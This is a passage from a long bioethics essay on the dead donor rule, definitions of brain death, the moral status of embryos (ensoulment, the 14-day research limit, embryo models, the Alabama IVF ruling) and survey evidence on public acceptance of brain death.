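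Norman Cantor, a law professor who reviewed *Rethinking Life and Death*, called Singer's picture of the old ethic a straw man. He had a point. Catholic theologians had allowed patients to refuse burdensome treatment since the sixteenth century, so letting Bland die was less of a break than Singer supposed. Singer's argument is strongest on organ removal, because those theologians never allowed a surgeon to cut out a living patient's heart. *The challenge of brain death for the sanctity of life ethic* (Singer, 2018) argues that, because some brain-dead bodies survive for a long time, either surgeons must stop taking vital organs from these patients, or people must accept that it is not wrong to kill an innocent human being who has irreversibly lost consciousness. Singer favours the second option. In a newspaper article excerpted in *Peter Singer on brain death* (2023), he added that such differences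 should be "hammered out in public".

### What the dead donor rule forbids

The choice is forced only if the dead donor rule is sound. Under this rule, surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead, and taking the organs must not cause death. According to *Donation after cardiocirculatory death*, the rule is meant to stop surgeons from killing patients, protect vulnerable patients from exploitation, preserve trust in doctors, and prevent anyone from treating a patient merely as a source of organs.

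That paper quotes an older description of the rule as unwritten, but some American states have put it into statutes. *Dead Donor Rule Disregarded* (Pope, 2026), a set of lecture slides by the law professor Thaddeus Pope, quotes a Maryland law that requires doctors to pronounce death before anyone removes a vital organ. Pope adds that, as further protection, transplant surgeons may not determine the donor's death and a patient counts as alive if there is doubt. Prosecutors have enforced the rule too. In California they charged a transplant surgeon, Hootan Roozrokh, with giving Ruben Navarro excessive narcotics and sedatives to hasten his death, but a jury acquitted Roozrokh after a two-month trial.

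Omelianchuk, in *How (not) to think of the 'dead-donor' rule*, divides the rule into the "Death Requirement" and the "Don't Kill" rule. A surgeon can break the first without breaking the second. In a domino donation, a patient with diseased lungs and a healthy heart receives a new heart and lungs together and gives the old heart to someone else. The surgeon takes a heart from a living donor without killing them. Paul Morrissey, a doctor, proposed removing both kidneys from a patient with hopeless brain damage shortly before withdrawing the ventilator. The patient would die from lack of breath long before losing the kidneys could be fatal. Omelianchuk thinks the ban on killing is the moral core of the rule, and that waiting for death is a precaution against killing.

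### Consent in place of death

Robert Truog proposed dropping the dead donor rule in his 1997 article "Is it time to abandon brain death?" He called brain death incoherent in theory and confused in practice, and thought its only remaining use was to obtain organs. He wanted doctors to go back to declaring death by the loss of circulation and breathing, and to decide separately when surgeons could take organs. *Defining the vital condition for organ donation* quotes a later version of the proposal, in which Truog replaced the rule with two principles, respect for persons and the duty not to harm.

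He and the bioethicist Franklin Miller argued in *Rethinking the ethics of vital organ donations* (2008) that surgeons already break the rule. They thought brain-dead donors were living organisms, for the reasons Shewmon gave, and they also had doubts about circulatory death. In donation after circulatory death, doctors withdraw life support by agreement, wait for the heart to stop, and usually declare death about five minutes later. Another team could often have restarted the heart at that point. The loss of circulation is *permanent*, because it will not reverse by itself and nobody will try to reverse it, but American law requires it to be *irreversible*, and it may not be.

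*Should the ethics of vital organ donations be reconsidered?* (2009) quotes at length from Miller and Truog's case for continuing to take organs from such patients. Their case can be put in four steps.

1. A patient, or someone speaking for the patient, may refuse a ventilator, and the doctor may then turn it off.
2. The doctor who turns it off causes the patient's death, just as a surgeon does who removes the heart.
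3. If the patient is about to die in this way and can feel nothing, removing the organs first takes away nothing the patient would have had.
4. A patient who loses nothing and has agreed to the operation is neither harmed nor wronged.

Omelianchuk rejects the second step. He imagines a scout whose leader stops breathing on a remote trail. The scout gives mouth-to-mouth resuscitation for an hour and then stops. The leader would have lived longer if the scout had continued, but it would be absurd to say that the scout killed him. In the same way, a doctor who turns off a ventilator lets the patient die of the injury, while a surgeon who removes the heart starts a new and fatal sequence of events.

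The example is persuasive, but if an enemy slipped into the hospital and switched off the same ventilator, most people would say that the enemy had killed the patient, although the physical act is the same as the doctor's. The difference seems to be that the doctor had permission. If so, the moral judgment of the act depends largely on permission, as Miller and Truog believe. This doesn't prove that permission could also justify removing a heart, since many people think a doctor may not do certain things even to someone who asks.

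Their argument also applies beyond brain death. *Should We Allow Organ Donation Euthanasia?* applies similar reasoning to any patient from whom doctors may withdraw life support, assuming that death does not necessarily harm such a patient. That could include a paralysed man who is fully awake and has decided to stop his ventilator. Truog, Miller and Halpern (2013) wrote in *The Dead-Donor Rule and the Future of Organ Donation* that some people near death may want to help others live "even if that means altering the timing or manner of their death."

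### Legally dead

Since few legislatures are likely to permit surgeons to kill with consent, Miller and Truog also make a more modest proposal, which is to keep the present law and admit that it contains a fiction. In *Changing the Conversation About Brain Death*, they compare "legally dead" with "legally blind". Many legally blind people can see something, but officials need a clear line for deciding who gets help, and nobody is deceived. Lawyers similarly treat a corporation as a person so that it can own property and be sued, without believing that it has a mind. On this account, a brain-dead patient is biologically alive, but resembles the dead closely enough for the law to treat the two alike.

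Truog told the Harvard Gazette that brain death is a reasonable place to draw the line because relatives can then recognise that the patient is never coming back. They can begin to mourn, and the patient can become a donor.

But people know that a corporation isn't a human being, while most families don't know that "dead" has a special meaning when a doctor uses it for a patient on a ventilator. *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* points out that hospitals would have to tell them. It adds that other permanently unconscious patients resemble the dead in the same respects, so the fiction could spread to them. *Death as the extinction of the source of value* objects that the theory would permit any standard that served a useful purpose. The comparison with blindness doesn't answer this objection, because a person wrongly classified as blind can still appeal, unlike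 a patient declared dead.

### A cluster with no single definition

Truog and Miller believe that biology settles when an organism dies. Winston Chiong (2005), whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, doubts that "death" can be defined as terms usually are, by a list of conditions that all deaths and only deaths meet. He treats life as a cluster of properties, including consciousness, breathing, heartbeat, growth and the coordinated working of the body. Something with all of them is alive, and something with none is dead. In between, some properties matter more than others. A severed head kept conscious would be alive, even though the organism was gone, while a robot can be complex and responsive without being alive.

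This would explain why both maps in the toy example fit every ordinary death. Chiong still rules out any standard that gives an absurd result in a clear case. He rejects the higher-brain view because it counts vegetative patients as dead even though they breathe and wake, and the circulatory standard because it could in principle count a conscious person as dead. That leaves the whole-brain standard, which society can adopt because it is practical.

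Supporters of the higher-brain view will deny that their verdict on vegetative patients is absurd, so Chiong needs more than his test to rule out their standard. T.K. is also a difficult case for him, because the boy had lost some of the properties in the cluster and kept others. On the cluster account, he may be a borderline case in which society has to choose. That answer is more candid than the integration theory's, but his mother still would not know whether her son is alive.

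### Choosing one's own definition

Robert Veatch held the higher-brain view himself, but thought that reasonable people would go on disagreeing about a question that science could not settle. He therefore wanted to let each person choose among circulatory, whole-brain and higher-brain criteria, with a default for anyone who had not chosen. Under his proposal, nobody could choose to count as dead while still conscious, or as alive after their circulation had stopped for good.

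Some laws already allow part of this choice. *Conscience in health care and the definitions of death* (Kato, 2013) compares New Jersey's exemption and a similar one in New York with Japan, where the circulatory standard remained the default even after the 2009 reform. But no jurisdiction lets people choose the higher-brain standard.

Critics reply that nurses would have to care for one patient and prepare another in the same condition for surgery. Parents would choose for children who had never thought about the question. And a man who shot two people and left both brain dead might be charged with murder for one and assault for the other, depending on what each victim believed. This last result has a partial precedent. In an English case of 1975, a stabbed woman refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds and died, and the court held her attacker responsible for her death. Her beliefs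 affected the charge, but only because they affected whether she died.

### Separate triggers

Veatch used the term "death behaviors" for what people do when someone dies: stop treatment, mourn, bury the body, transfer property and free the spouse to remarry. A single moment of death triggers all of these, but it does not have to. Amir Halevy and Baruch Brody argued in 1993 that there is no sharp boundary between life and death and that the line should be drawn in different places for different purposes. Suppose again that a patient's brain dies on Monday and the heart would stop on Thursday if nobody intervened.

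| What people do | A possible trigger | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| End treatment | Treatment is hopeless or the patient has refused it | Monday, or before |
| Remove organs | All brain function has gone and the patient had consented | Monday |
| Mourn | The relatives feel that the person has gone | Whenever they do |
| Transfer property | A date fixed by law for everyone | Monday or Thursday |
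| Bury the body | The heart has stopped for good | Thursday |

Some of this separation has already happened. Since the Quinlan ruling, doctors have been able to end treatment before a patient is dead. Relatives, too, often begin to grieve before a death. Property is harder to separate, because an heir must not be able to pick a convenient date. In the case of Hugh and Lucy Smith, the order of their deaths mattered. Many American states now avoid such disputes by requiring an heir to outlive the deceased by 120 hours, though the count still has to start from a date of death.

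The scheme works well for everything except the second row. If the patient's legal date of death were Thursday, a surgeon who took the heart on Monday would have ended a life and would need an exception to homicide law. If the legal date were Monday to avoid this, it would once again depend on organ removal for every other purpose too. Separate triggers therefore make the dispute much smaller, but they don't remove the need to decide whether surgeons may kill.

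### Replies from Bernat and others

James Bernat continued to hold that death is a biological event, for people as for other animals. Doctors can choose when to declare a death, but that doesn't make the death itself a choice. This is a fair objection to Veatch, but it has less force against Truog and Miller, who agree that death is biological and say that brain-dead patients have not yet died.

Bernat's other reply is about policy. In *Life or Death for the Dead-Donor Rule?*, Bernat (2013) adopted a test from the lawyer John Robertson, who asked how any change to the rule would affect vulnerable people and public trust. Bernat wanted conclusive answers before anyone abandoned the rule, and preferred to find more organs by improving how hospitals talk to families. *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* describes how such a conversation might go without the rule. A doctor would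 tell relatives that the patient is not dead, and that removing the organs now would cause death but make the transplant more likely to succeed. The surgeon Francis Delmonico told Harvard Medicine that, between trust and expediency, he was "prioritizing trust".

Surveys can test whether families would recoil, and Pope cites 70 per cent support for taking organs from some patients who are not dead. Concealment can damage trust too, if people later learn that "dead" did not mean what they thought. *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination* raises a stronger objection, warning that doctors are often wrong about who will die. Miller and Truog's third step assumes that the patient is about to die anyway. When the doctor is wrong, the operation ends a life that might have continued, and nobody will discover the mistake.

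Treating the line as a choice is also dangerous. A surgeon who is short of organs always has a reason to move it, and the patients who would newly count as dead cannot object. The three doctors who proposed a wider definition of death in 2025 gave the supply of organs as their first reason. The line protects nobody if people can move it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Truog could reply that consent and the absence of harm would be fixed limits, and that under the present system the line has already moved without anyone being asked. His limits do protect people who refuse to donate. They are weaker for patients who never expressed a wish, because those patients depend on a relative's consent and a doctor's judgment that they have nothing to lose.

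People can admit that donors are alive and still keep the rule. Potts (2007), in *Truthfulness in transplantation*, welcomed this admission about donors declared dead after the heart stops, and concluded that doctors should stop taking their organs because doctors must not kill. Singer and the Catholic ethicist Charles Camosy, who disagree about a great deal, wrote together in *When do we die?*, in the Oman Observer, that many people declared brain dead are living human beings.

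### Pope's three options

In March 2026 Pope argued that following American transplant rules breaches the dead donor rule every day, and that congressional hearings had made this hard to ignore. Deceased donors provided about 42,000 of the roughly 49,000 transplants in 2025, so the issue affects most transplants. He gave three options.

The first option is to abandon the dead donor rule and let people decide when they are "dead enough" to donate. The second is to change transplant practice to comply with the rule. Doctors would declare brain death only if the brain had also stopped regulating hormones, wait longer than five minutes after the heart stopped, and no longer restart blood flow in a donor's body. Pope expects that this would make many fewer organs available and strain intensive-care units. The third is to widen the legal standard of death to fit what doctors already do, as the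 stalled attempt to revise the Uniform Act tried to do. His slides also list carrying on as before. He concedes that this "rough fix" has worked but doubts it can last.

Only the second option would change what happens to current donors. Under the first and third, surgeons could keep removing hearts from these patients as they do now. The first would require the surgeon to tell the family that the operation will end the patient's life, while the third would allow the surgeon to say that the patient is already dead.

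## When a human life begins to count: ensoulment, embryos and persons

An embryo gradually gains the features that a dying patient loses, and people who value different features disagree about when it begins to count. It has its own set of human genes within about a day of fertilization, and its heart starts to beat after three weeks. It probably cannot feel anything until months later, and it will not reason until well after birth. Most Christians in medieval Europe held that a human life counted fully from ensoulment, which they dated using a theory of pregnancy that biologists later showed was wrong.

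### Plant, animal, human

Aristotle thought that semen acted on menstrual blood much as rennet curdles milk. The resulting embryo at first could only feed and grow, like a plant. It then gained an animal's power to sense, and lastly reason, which he thought came from outside. He reported that a male fetus lost on the fortieth day was the size of a large ant and had visible limbs, but that a female took about three months to reach this stage. In the *Politics* he allowed abortion only before sensation and life had begun.

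Aquinas adapted these stages in the thirteenth century. Since he held that the soul is the form of the body, he thought matter could not receive a human soul until it had suitable organs. In his account, the embryo first had a plant's soul, then an animal's soul that replaced it, and finally a rational soul that God created. He condemned abortion at every stage but counted it as homicide only once the embryo had a rational soul.

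William Harvey, physician to Charles I, dissected deer from the royal parks to look for Aristotle's curdled mass. In 1651 he reported that he had found no such mass in the womb for weeks after mating. Karl Ernst von Baer identified the mammalian egg in 1827, and in 1876 Oscar Hertwig watched the nuclei of a sperm and an egg unite in a sea urchin. A fertilized egg directs its own development, so semen does not shape the embryo from outside.

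These discoveries did not overturn Aquinas's principle that a rational soul needs a suitable body. Joseph Donceel, a Jesuit philosopher, argued in 1970 that such a body must include a brain, and especially a cortex, so there is no human person until at least several weeks after fertilization. John Haldane and Patrick Lee replied in 2003 that Aquinas would have dated ensoulment to fertilization if he had known that the embryo builds its own organs. Catholics who shared the doctrine of the soul as form thus disagreed about when a human life begins, as they had about brain death.

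### What the Vatican protects

Church penalties for abortion had followed the old stages of ensoulment, with one brief exception. In 1588 Sixtus V punished abortion at any stage as homicide, but three years later Gregory XIV limited the most severe penalties to the abortion of an ensouled fetus. In 1869 Pius IX listed abortion among the offences that brought automatic excommunication, without mentioning ensoulment. This removed the distinction from the penalties, but he did not rule on when the soul arrives.

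The Vatican has still not ruled on when the soul arrives. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Declaration on Procured Abortion* (1974) expressly leaves the question aside in a footnote, because Catholic authors disagreed and science could not decide between them. The footnote gives two reasons why abortion is wrong anyway. First, even if the soul comes late, a human life is already there, "preparing for and calling for a soul". Second, it is enough that the soul is probably present. Nobody can prove that it is absent, so anyone who kills the embryo accepts the risk of killing a person.

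In its *Instruction on Respect for Human Life in Its Origin* (1987), the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith required people to treat the embryo "as a person from the moment of conception". It again avoided a formal philosophical commitment, but asked how a human individual could not be a human person. It repeated the rule in 2008.

The argument from risk is a form of caution, like the presumption in favour of life that Pius XII applied to patients on ventilators. The argument that a human life is already under way is closer to rebinding, because it attaches the protection to an organism that biologists can identify. If God revealed that the soul arrives in the sixth week, the argument from risk would no longer apply to earlier abortions, but the Congregation would still condemn them because they end a human life that is calling for a soul.

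Catholics condemned early abortion long before anyone had seen a human egg. The 1974 declaration slightly exaggerates in calling this condemnation unanimous. According to DeMarco, the Jesuit Tomás Sánchez thought a girl could lawfully abort a fetus that had no soul yet if she would otherwise be killed or disgraced. Innocent XI rejected that opinion in 1679. So abortion was mostly prohibited whether or not the fetus had a soul, though the gravity of the offence depended on ensoulment. The Church now treats the earliest abortions as seriously as later ones out of caution.

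Caution has the same weakness here as in Jonas's argument about brain death. If nobody can ever prove that the soul is absent, no evidence could overturn the presumption. Caution can also do harm, and the Congregation acknowledged that refusing an abortion may endanger a woman's health or even her life.

### A new organism

Many opponents of abortion and embryo research make their case without appealing to a soul. In *Embryo* (2008), Robert George and Christopher Tollefsen argue that each of us is a human organism that began at fertilization. They hold that this organism has value because of the kind of thing it is, so its value can't depend on abilities it gains later and may lose.

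The biology in this argument is mostly sound. Fertilization takes about a day, and in humans the two sets of chromosomes come together only as the cell prepares to divide. Conception therefore has no single moment, but a process that lasts a day can still mark a beginning.

Twinning is a more serious difficulty. In about one birth in 250, a single embryo has split into identical twins, usually within the first two weeks. If the original embryo was a human individual, it can't be identical to both twins, and there is no reason to say it is one rather than the other. Parfit's imagined case of the divided brain raises the same problem, but twinning actually happens. Norman Ford, a Catholic priest, concluded in *When Did I Begin?* (1988) that no human individual exists until twinning is no longer possible.

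Defenders reply that a flatworm cut in two can become two flatworms, yet nobody doubts that it was one flatworm before. Driesch's sea-urchin embryos were also single organisms before he shook them apart. These examples show that something can be one organism even though it could become two, but they don't settle whether the first embryo dies when it splits, and few people think anyone should mourn it.

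Another objection is that the early embryo is only a cluster of similar cells inside a membrane, with too little coordination to be an organism. But its cells exchange signals, and some soon form the outer layer that will become part of the placenta. So the dispute is about how much integration makes something an organism, a question physiologists could not settle in T.K.'s case either.

A large share of embryos, perhaps half, die naturally before birth, many before the woman knows she is pregnant. Toby Ord argued in *The Scourge* (2008) that if each embryo is a person, this is one of the greatest causes of death in the world, yet almost nobody campaigns for research to prevent it. His point mainly weakens the claim that people already believe embryos have the same value as adults. The high death rate doesn't show that embryos lack value, since infants mattered even when many of them died.

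### Fourteen days

In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock had to recommend what scientists could do with embryos left over from *in vitro* fertilization (IVF). It addressed "how it is right to treat the human embryo" and declined to say when a person begins. It proposed allowing research for up to 14 days after fertilization. The *primitive streak*, a thickened line of cells that marks the future axis of the body, appears at about that time. An embryo usually forms one streak, and after that it rarely splits into twins.

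Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* recounts Warnock saying that a clear limit mattered because "everyone can count up to 14". But her committee did not choose the number arbitrarily. Unlike the Harvard committee, it presented the limit as a moral decision informed by biology. The rule has lasted for decades among people who disagree about why embryos matter.

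For most of its history, the 14-day limit on embryo research did not restrict researchers, because they could not keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept some alive for about 13 days and stopped because of the rule. The British regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), has since recommended that the government extend the limit. Supporters hope to learn more about miscarriage and congenital disorders. Some opponents reject all embryo research. The HFEA acknowledged that others think scientists should first learn more from research within the current limit.

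The usual proposal is 28 days. Briefly's *Human embryo research*, a digest of one argument for that limit, gives the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, as a visible marker. Researchers could then study development up to a point before neurons and sensation arise. The limit would depend on whether anyone could feel anything, rather than on whether there is one individual, which is the concern behind the primitive streak. In the terms used for death, supporters of 28 days are proposing a new definition of what matters and a matching criterion.

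The limit was still 14 days in late 2026. In July, the HFEA (2026) expected the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, to report on the rule in the autumn. For this review, the Council's *Public dialogue* used nine fictional conversations to let members of the public consider three possible approaches. France is also due to update its bioethics law, and Willows (2026), in *Embryo research and stem cells in France*, considered what the update might change.

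International guidelines keep the existing limit too, but allow for extending it. The International Society for Stem Cell Research's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025) permits reviewed research until 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. A review body could consider approving a longer period where the public broadly supports it and the law allows it. The Society thought passing the limit was not yet technically possible, whereas the HFEA's chief executive called it "increasingly possible".

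### Embryos without fertilization

Scientists can now get stem cells to form structures that resemble early embryos, without using an egg or sperm. These *stem-cell-based embryo models* allow embryo-like development without fertilization, much as the ventilator allowed a heart to keep beating after the brain had stopped working. A perfect model would have the same moral status as an embryo if that status depends on the capacity to develop into a baby, but no special status if it depends on fertilization.

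The HFEA takes the second view of ordinary embryos. Its *Modernising fertility law* justifies their special status by their potential, which distinguishes them from all other human tissue. The ISSCR once applied similar reasoning to embryo models. It required stricter oversight of "integrated" models, which had both the embryo's own tissues and those that support it, because they had greater potential. According to PET's *Complexity without ethics*, critics pointed out that some "non-integrated" models had also developed complex structures.

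The ISSCR dropped the distinction in 2025. Its guidelines now require review of every three-dimensional, organised model, with more scrutiny for more complex ones and a time limit for each experiment. They forbid anyone to put a model in a womb or try to grow one to viability outside the body. These bans sensibly protect any child who might result, but they also rule out the only direct test of whether a model has an embryo's potential. In 2023, researchers in China put monkey models in the wombs of eight females. Three showed early signs of pregnancy, but none developed a fetus.

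According to PET's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation*, the Nuffield Council wants the law to distinguish stem-cell-based embryo models from embryos and to prevent scientists from making models that can feel pain or have awareness. A model could in principle become aware without any prospect of becoming a baby, so a rule based only on that potential would not cover it. In 2026 Naomi Moris and colleagues proposed an ethical framework for the research, which Starr (2026) discussed in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*.

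### Brain life

If a human being dies when the brain stops working, it seems natural that one should begin when the brain starts working. This idea appeals to people who want one standard for when life begins and when it ends. Baruch Brody defended a version of it in 1975 and put the start of brain function at about six weeks. John Goldenring called it the "brain-life theory" in 1985 and chose eight weeks.

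If a human life begins to count when the brain starts working, the date depends on why the brain matters. Some electrical activity begins within the first two months, but the connections between the cortex and the rest of the brain that awareness seems to need form at around 24 weeks. Someone who defines death as the permanent loss of awareness (the higher-brain view) should choose the later date.

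If brain death counts as death because the brain integrates the body, then an embryo is already an organism before it has a brain, since it grows and coordinates its parts without one. Whatever date is chosen for when a life begins to count, a patient whose brain has died will never be conscious again, while a healthy embryo probably will be conscious within months. Brain death requires an irreversible loss, and the embryo's lack of consciousness is probably temporary. The symmetry between the beginning and end of life therefore holds only for people who think that a being that has not yet had a mind has nothing to lose.

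### Persons and the newborn

Michael Tooley argued in *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972) that a fetus has no right to life because it has no idea of being a self that lasts through time. On his account, a right to something depends on being able to want it, and nobody can want to go on living without that idea.

Tooley used an example about kittens to argue that the potential to develop a mind like ours does not give a being a right to life. Suppose an injection would cause kittens to develop such minds. He thought it would not be wrong to withhold the injection. He also thought it would not be seriously wrong to give an injected kitten an antidote, or to kill it, before its mind had changed. The injected kitten has the same potential as a fetus, so if that potential does not give the kitten a right to life, it does not give the fetus one either. Critics reply that the kitten needs an outsider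 to give it a new nature, while a fetus develops by its own nature. Tooley answers that, once injected, the kitten also develops by itself.

In *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion* (1973), Mary Anne Warren asked how a space traveller would recognise persons on another planet. Her criteria were consciousness (especially the ability to feel pain), reasoning, self-motivated activity, communication and a concept of oneself. She argued that a person need not meet all of these criteria, but that a being that meets none of them is not a person.

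Newborn babies can feel pain, but they cannot reason or think of themselves as lasting selves. They fail Tooley's test and do badly on Warren's, much as they would fail Locke's. Tooley accepted that killing a newborn shortly after birth was not seriously wrong in itself. Warren tried to avoid this conclusion in a postscript, arguing that infanticide is usually wrong because other people care about babies and would adopt them. But this protects a baby only because other people value it, roughly as they might value a painting, so a baby nobody wanted would not be protected.

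Most people are more certain that killing babies is wrong than of any theory of personhood, so this is a very strong objection. Tooley could answer that some ancient societies abandoned unwanted infants without thinking it murder. That shows the conviction is not universal, but it is little reason to reject it. A defender could instead lower the standard to the capacity to feel, which would protect babies and late fetuses. It would also protect mice and chickens, so something else must explain why killing a baby is worse.

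### A future like ours

In *Why Abortion Is Immoral* (1989), Don Marquis argued that killing an adult is wrong because it takes away a valuable future of experiences, projects and pleasures. A fetus normally has a future like ours, so he concluded that killing it is seriously wrong for the same reason. His argument does not depend on souls or on the idea of a person. It explains why killing a baby is wrong, and it also implies that a permanently unconscious patient has no such future to lose, even if the heart is still beating.

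One objection to Marquis's argument against abortion is that a sperm and an egg also have a future, so contraception would be wrong too. Marquis replied that before fertilization no single thing has that future. This reply weakens his case for the earliest embryos, which may become twins, and he allowed that very early abortions might be an exception.

McMahan's more fundamental objection is that if each of us is a mind and not an organism, the fetus will never have the adult's experiences. It will only produce the brain of someone who will have them. McMahan thinks that even after a mind appears, it has only a weak stake in its distant future, because almost no memories or intentions connect it to that future. Someone who thinks we are organisms will reject this and say that the fetus has its whole future to lose. Marquis avoided defining a person, but his argument still depends on what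 sort of thing we are, a question that also divides the two main accounts of brain death.

### Alabama

Judges had to choose among these views in a case from Mobile, Alabama. In December 2020 a hospital patient walked into a fertility clinic's storage area, picked up several frozen embryos, and dropped them on the floor when the cold burned his hand. Three couples sued under an 1872 state law that lets parents claim for the wrongful death of a "minor child". On 16 February 2024 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the law covered embryos outside the womb (Piatt and Goldsmith, *LePage v. Center for Reproductive Medicine, P.C.*, 2024). According to the law firm Goodwin (2024), every court that had previously considered such a claim for an IVF embryo had rejected it.

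The court described an unborn child as a "genetically unique" human being. Genetic uniqueness can't be the source of a child's value, since identical twins share their genes. Justice Greg Cook objected that the ruling stretched the law beyond its meaning in 1872, as the Federalist Society's *IVF and the Original Meaning of "Minor Child"* recounts. Nobody in 1872 could keep a human embryo alive outside the body, so legislators had no reason to decide whether "child" included one. Their use of "child" fits both readings, just as older uses of "dead" fit both views of the ventilated patient.

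Several clinics stopped offering IVF. Within three weeks the legislature gave IVF providers civil and criminal immunity, but Fortune's *Alabama governor signs law protecting IVF providers* (2024) reports that Republican lawmakers avoided proposals to settle the embryo's legal status. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the clinic's appeal in October, and the last of the three couples dropped their case in December, according to ABC News' *Couple drops lawsuit that led to Alabama frozen embryo ruling*. A frozen embryo in Alabama therefore counts as a child under the wrongful-death law, but a clinic that destroys one has broad immunity, so the new rule forbids very little that the old one allowed.

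An anti-abortion group has sued seven fertility clinics in Utah for disposing of embryos, according to *Lawsuits challenging embryo disposal could hinder IVF* in The Highland County Press. In June 2026, a federal funding notice for "embryo adoption" described IVF embryos as "children who already exist and are in need of a family". But state adoption laws don't classify embryos as children, so clinics often transfer them by contract as property, as Cromer (2026) points out in *Embryo personhood, once on the margins of abortion debates*. Weinstock (2026), in *IVF Patients, Doctors Navigate Fetal Personhood Laws' Unknowns*, found patients and clinics confused and worried about fetal personhood laws in several states.

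### What better embryology could settle

The people in these disputes almost all accept the same timetable of development but disagree about which event on it matters. Each choice corresponds naturally to a view of death.

| Where the line falls | Roughly when | What has value | Matching view of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertilization | First day | A living human organism | Death is the end of the body's integration |
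| Primitive streak | Two weeks | An organism that will not become two | The same |
| First brain activity | Six to eight weeks | A working brain | Whole-brain view |
| Connections needed for awareness | About 24 weeks | The capacity for consciousness | Higher-brain view |
| A concept of oneself | After birth | A being who can want a future | Loss of memory and reason |

Not everyone pairs the views this way. John Paul II defended embryos from conception and also accepted a brain-based criterion of death.

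The date at which a fetus can first feel pain is still uncertain. Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists concluded in 2022 that a fetus is unlikely to feel pain before 28 weeks. In 2020, Stuart Derbyshire, who supports abortion rights, and John Bockmann, who opposes abortion, jointly argued that pain might be possible from as early as 12 weeks. Better evidence could settle this, and it ought to influence anyone who draws the line at the capacity to feel. It would not change the views of George and Tollefsen, who think the embryo counts from the first day, or of Tooley, who thinks that feeling pain gives a being a claim not to be hurt but no right to go on living.

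Agreement about the embryo's status would not settle the ethics of abortion either. In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined that you wake up connected to a famous violinist who will die unless he uses your kidneys for nine months. He is plainly a person, but she argued that you may disconnect yourself, because a right to life does not include a right to use someone else's body. Her argument does not apply to an embryo in a laboratory dish or a freezer, so people who agree about abortion can still disagree about embryo research and IVF.

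## What people believe and feel after the concept has changed

Changing the legal definition of death does not by itself change what families believe. A mother who is told that her son is brain dead may ask the doctors to keep treating him for different reasons. She may not know that the law counts him as dead. She may know this but think the law is wrong. Or she may accept that he is dead but still be unable to treat a warm body with a pulse as a corpse. In a 2022 article, the American physicians Wynne Morrison and Matthew Kirschen called such objections informational, principled and emotional, respectively.

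Most people who object because they do not know the rule that brain death counts as death would probably stop once someone explained it. People who reject the rule would probably keep objecting, and would also want treatment for themselves if they were brain-dead. People who still feel that a patient with a beating heart is alive would probably accept that the patient is dead but hesitate to act on it.

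### Who accepts brain death

In *"Brain Death" and Organ Retrieval* (1989), Stuart Youngner and colleagues interviewed 195 American doctors and nurses likely to take part in organ donation. Only 35 per cent correctly identified the legal and medical criteria for death. When asked what they themselves took death to be, 58 per cent did not use any coherent concept consistently. For example, a nurse would be inconsistent if she called a brain-dead patient dead because he would never wake, but called a vegetative patient alive although he would never wake either. Another 19 per cent held a concept of death under which vegetative patients would also be dead.

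For *Death and organ procurement*, Siminoff, Burant and Youngner (2004) telephoned 1,351 randomly chosen adults in Ohio and described three patients to them. Of these adults, 86 per cent said the brain-dead patient was dead, 57 per cent said the same of the patient in a coma, and 34 per cent of the patient in a vegetative state. Yet only about a third believed a brain-dead person was legally dead. According to *Many people still misunderstand "brain death" and its relation to organ donation*, a US government summary of the survey, 28 per cent thought brain-dead patients could still hear. Nearly 60 per cent thought doctors stopped the ventilator before removing organs.

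Many of these people therefore reached the official verdict without knowing the rule behind it. Their answers about the comatose patient suggest they were judging by whether the patient would ever wake, which is closer to the higher-brain view than to the law.

*A scoping review of the perceptions of death* (Skowronski, Ramnani and colleagues, 2021) covers 45 surveys published up to October 2020. In most of those that included brain death, about 75 per cent of respondents accepted it as the death of the person. But most of the respondents worked in health care, and a large share of the surveys came from North America. Acceptance is often much lower elsewhere. The table adds a national Canadian survey from 2023 and two surveys of students, *Attitudes toward organ donation among university students in the United Arab Emirates* and *Brain Death Knowledge and Attitudes Among Fourth-Year Medical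 Students*, the second from Saudi Arabia.

| Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,351 adults in Ohio | Is this brain-dead patient dead? | 86% said yes |
| Canadian public | Is this brain-dead patient dead? | 67% said yes |
| 418 health workers in Qatar | Is brain death equivalent to death? | 47% of doctors and 18% of nurses said yes |
| University students in the United Arab Emirates | Is brain death equivalent to death? | 43% said yes |
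| 142 medical students in Saudi Arabia | Do you agree with the diagnosis of brain death? | 37% agreed, 40% were neutral, 23% disagreed |

The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, and the low figures may have different causes. Fewer than half of the Qatari health workers knew that their country's law recognised brain death, so some may have answered as they did because they did not know the law. In the Emirates, 84 per cent of the students had heard of brain death, and most of those who did not accept it gave the continuing heartbeat as their reason.

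Someone may also accept the concept but doubt that doctors apply it correctly. Skowronski and colleagues include a survey of 434 Saudi students in which half cited mistrust of the medical staff's diagnosis as a reason for not supporting donation. Only 48 per cent of 702 Swedish intensive-care nurses trusted a diagnosis of brain death without a confirming scan of the brain's blood vessels. Skowronski and colleagues complain that many surveys assume such doubts show a lack of knowledge, when some respondents may have understood the concept and rejected it.

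### After someone explains the rule

In *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*, Ludka, Hurse and Brummett (2025) showed 1,386 Americans a two-minute video about brain death before asking for their opinions. Participants scored an average of 88 per cent on a five-question quiz after the video. They then read about a patient, C.H., whom a neurologist had declared brain dead. The family objected that C.H. was not dead until the heart stopped.

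After the video, 81 per cent correctly said that C.H. was dead under American law. But 42 per cent of all participants thought the hospital should have to continue treatment if the family rejected brain death. Fewer wanted such treatment for themselves (24 per cent) or a relative (27 per cent). Many people were apparently willing to let another family follow a view they did not share, so the 42 per cent figure overstates how many reject brain death.

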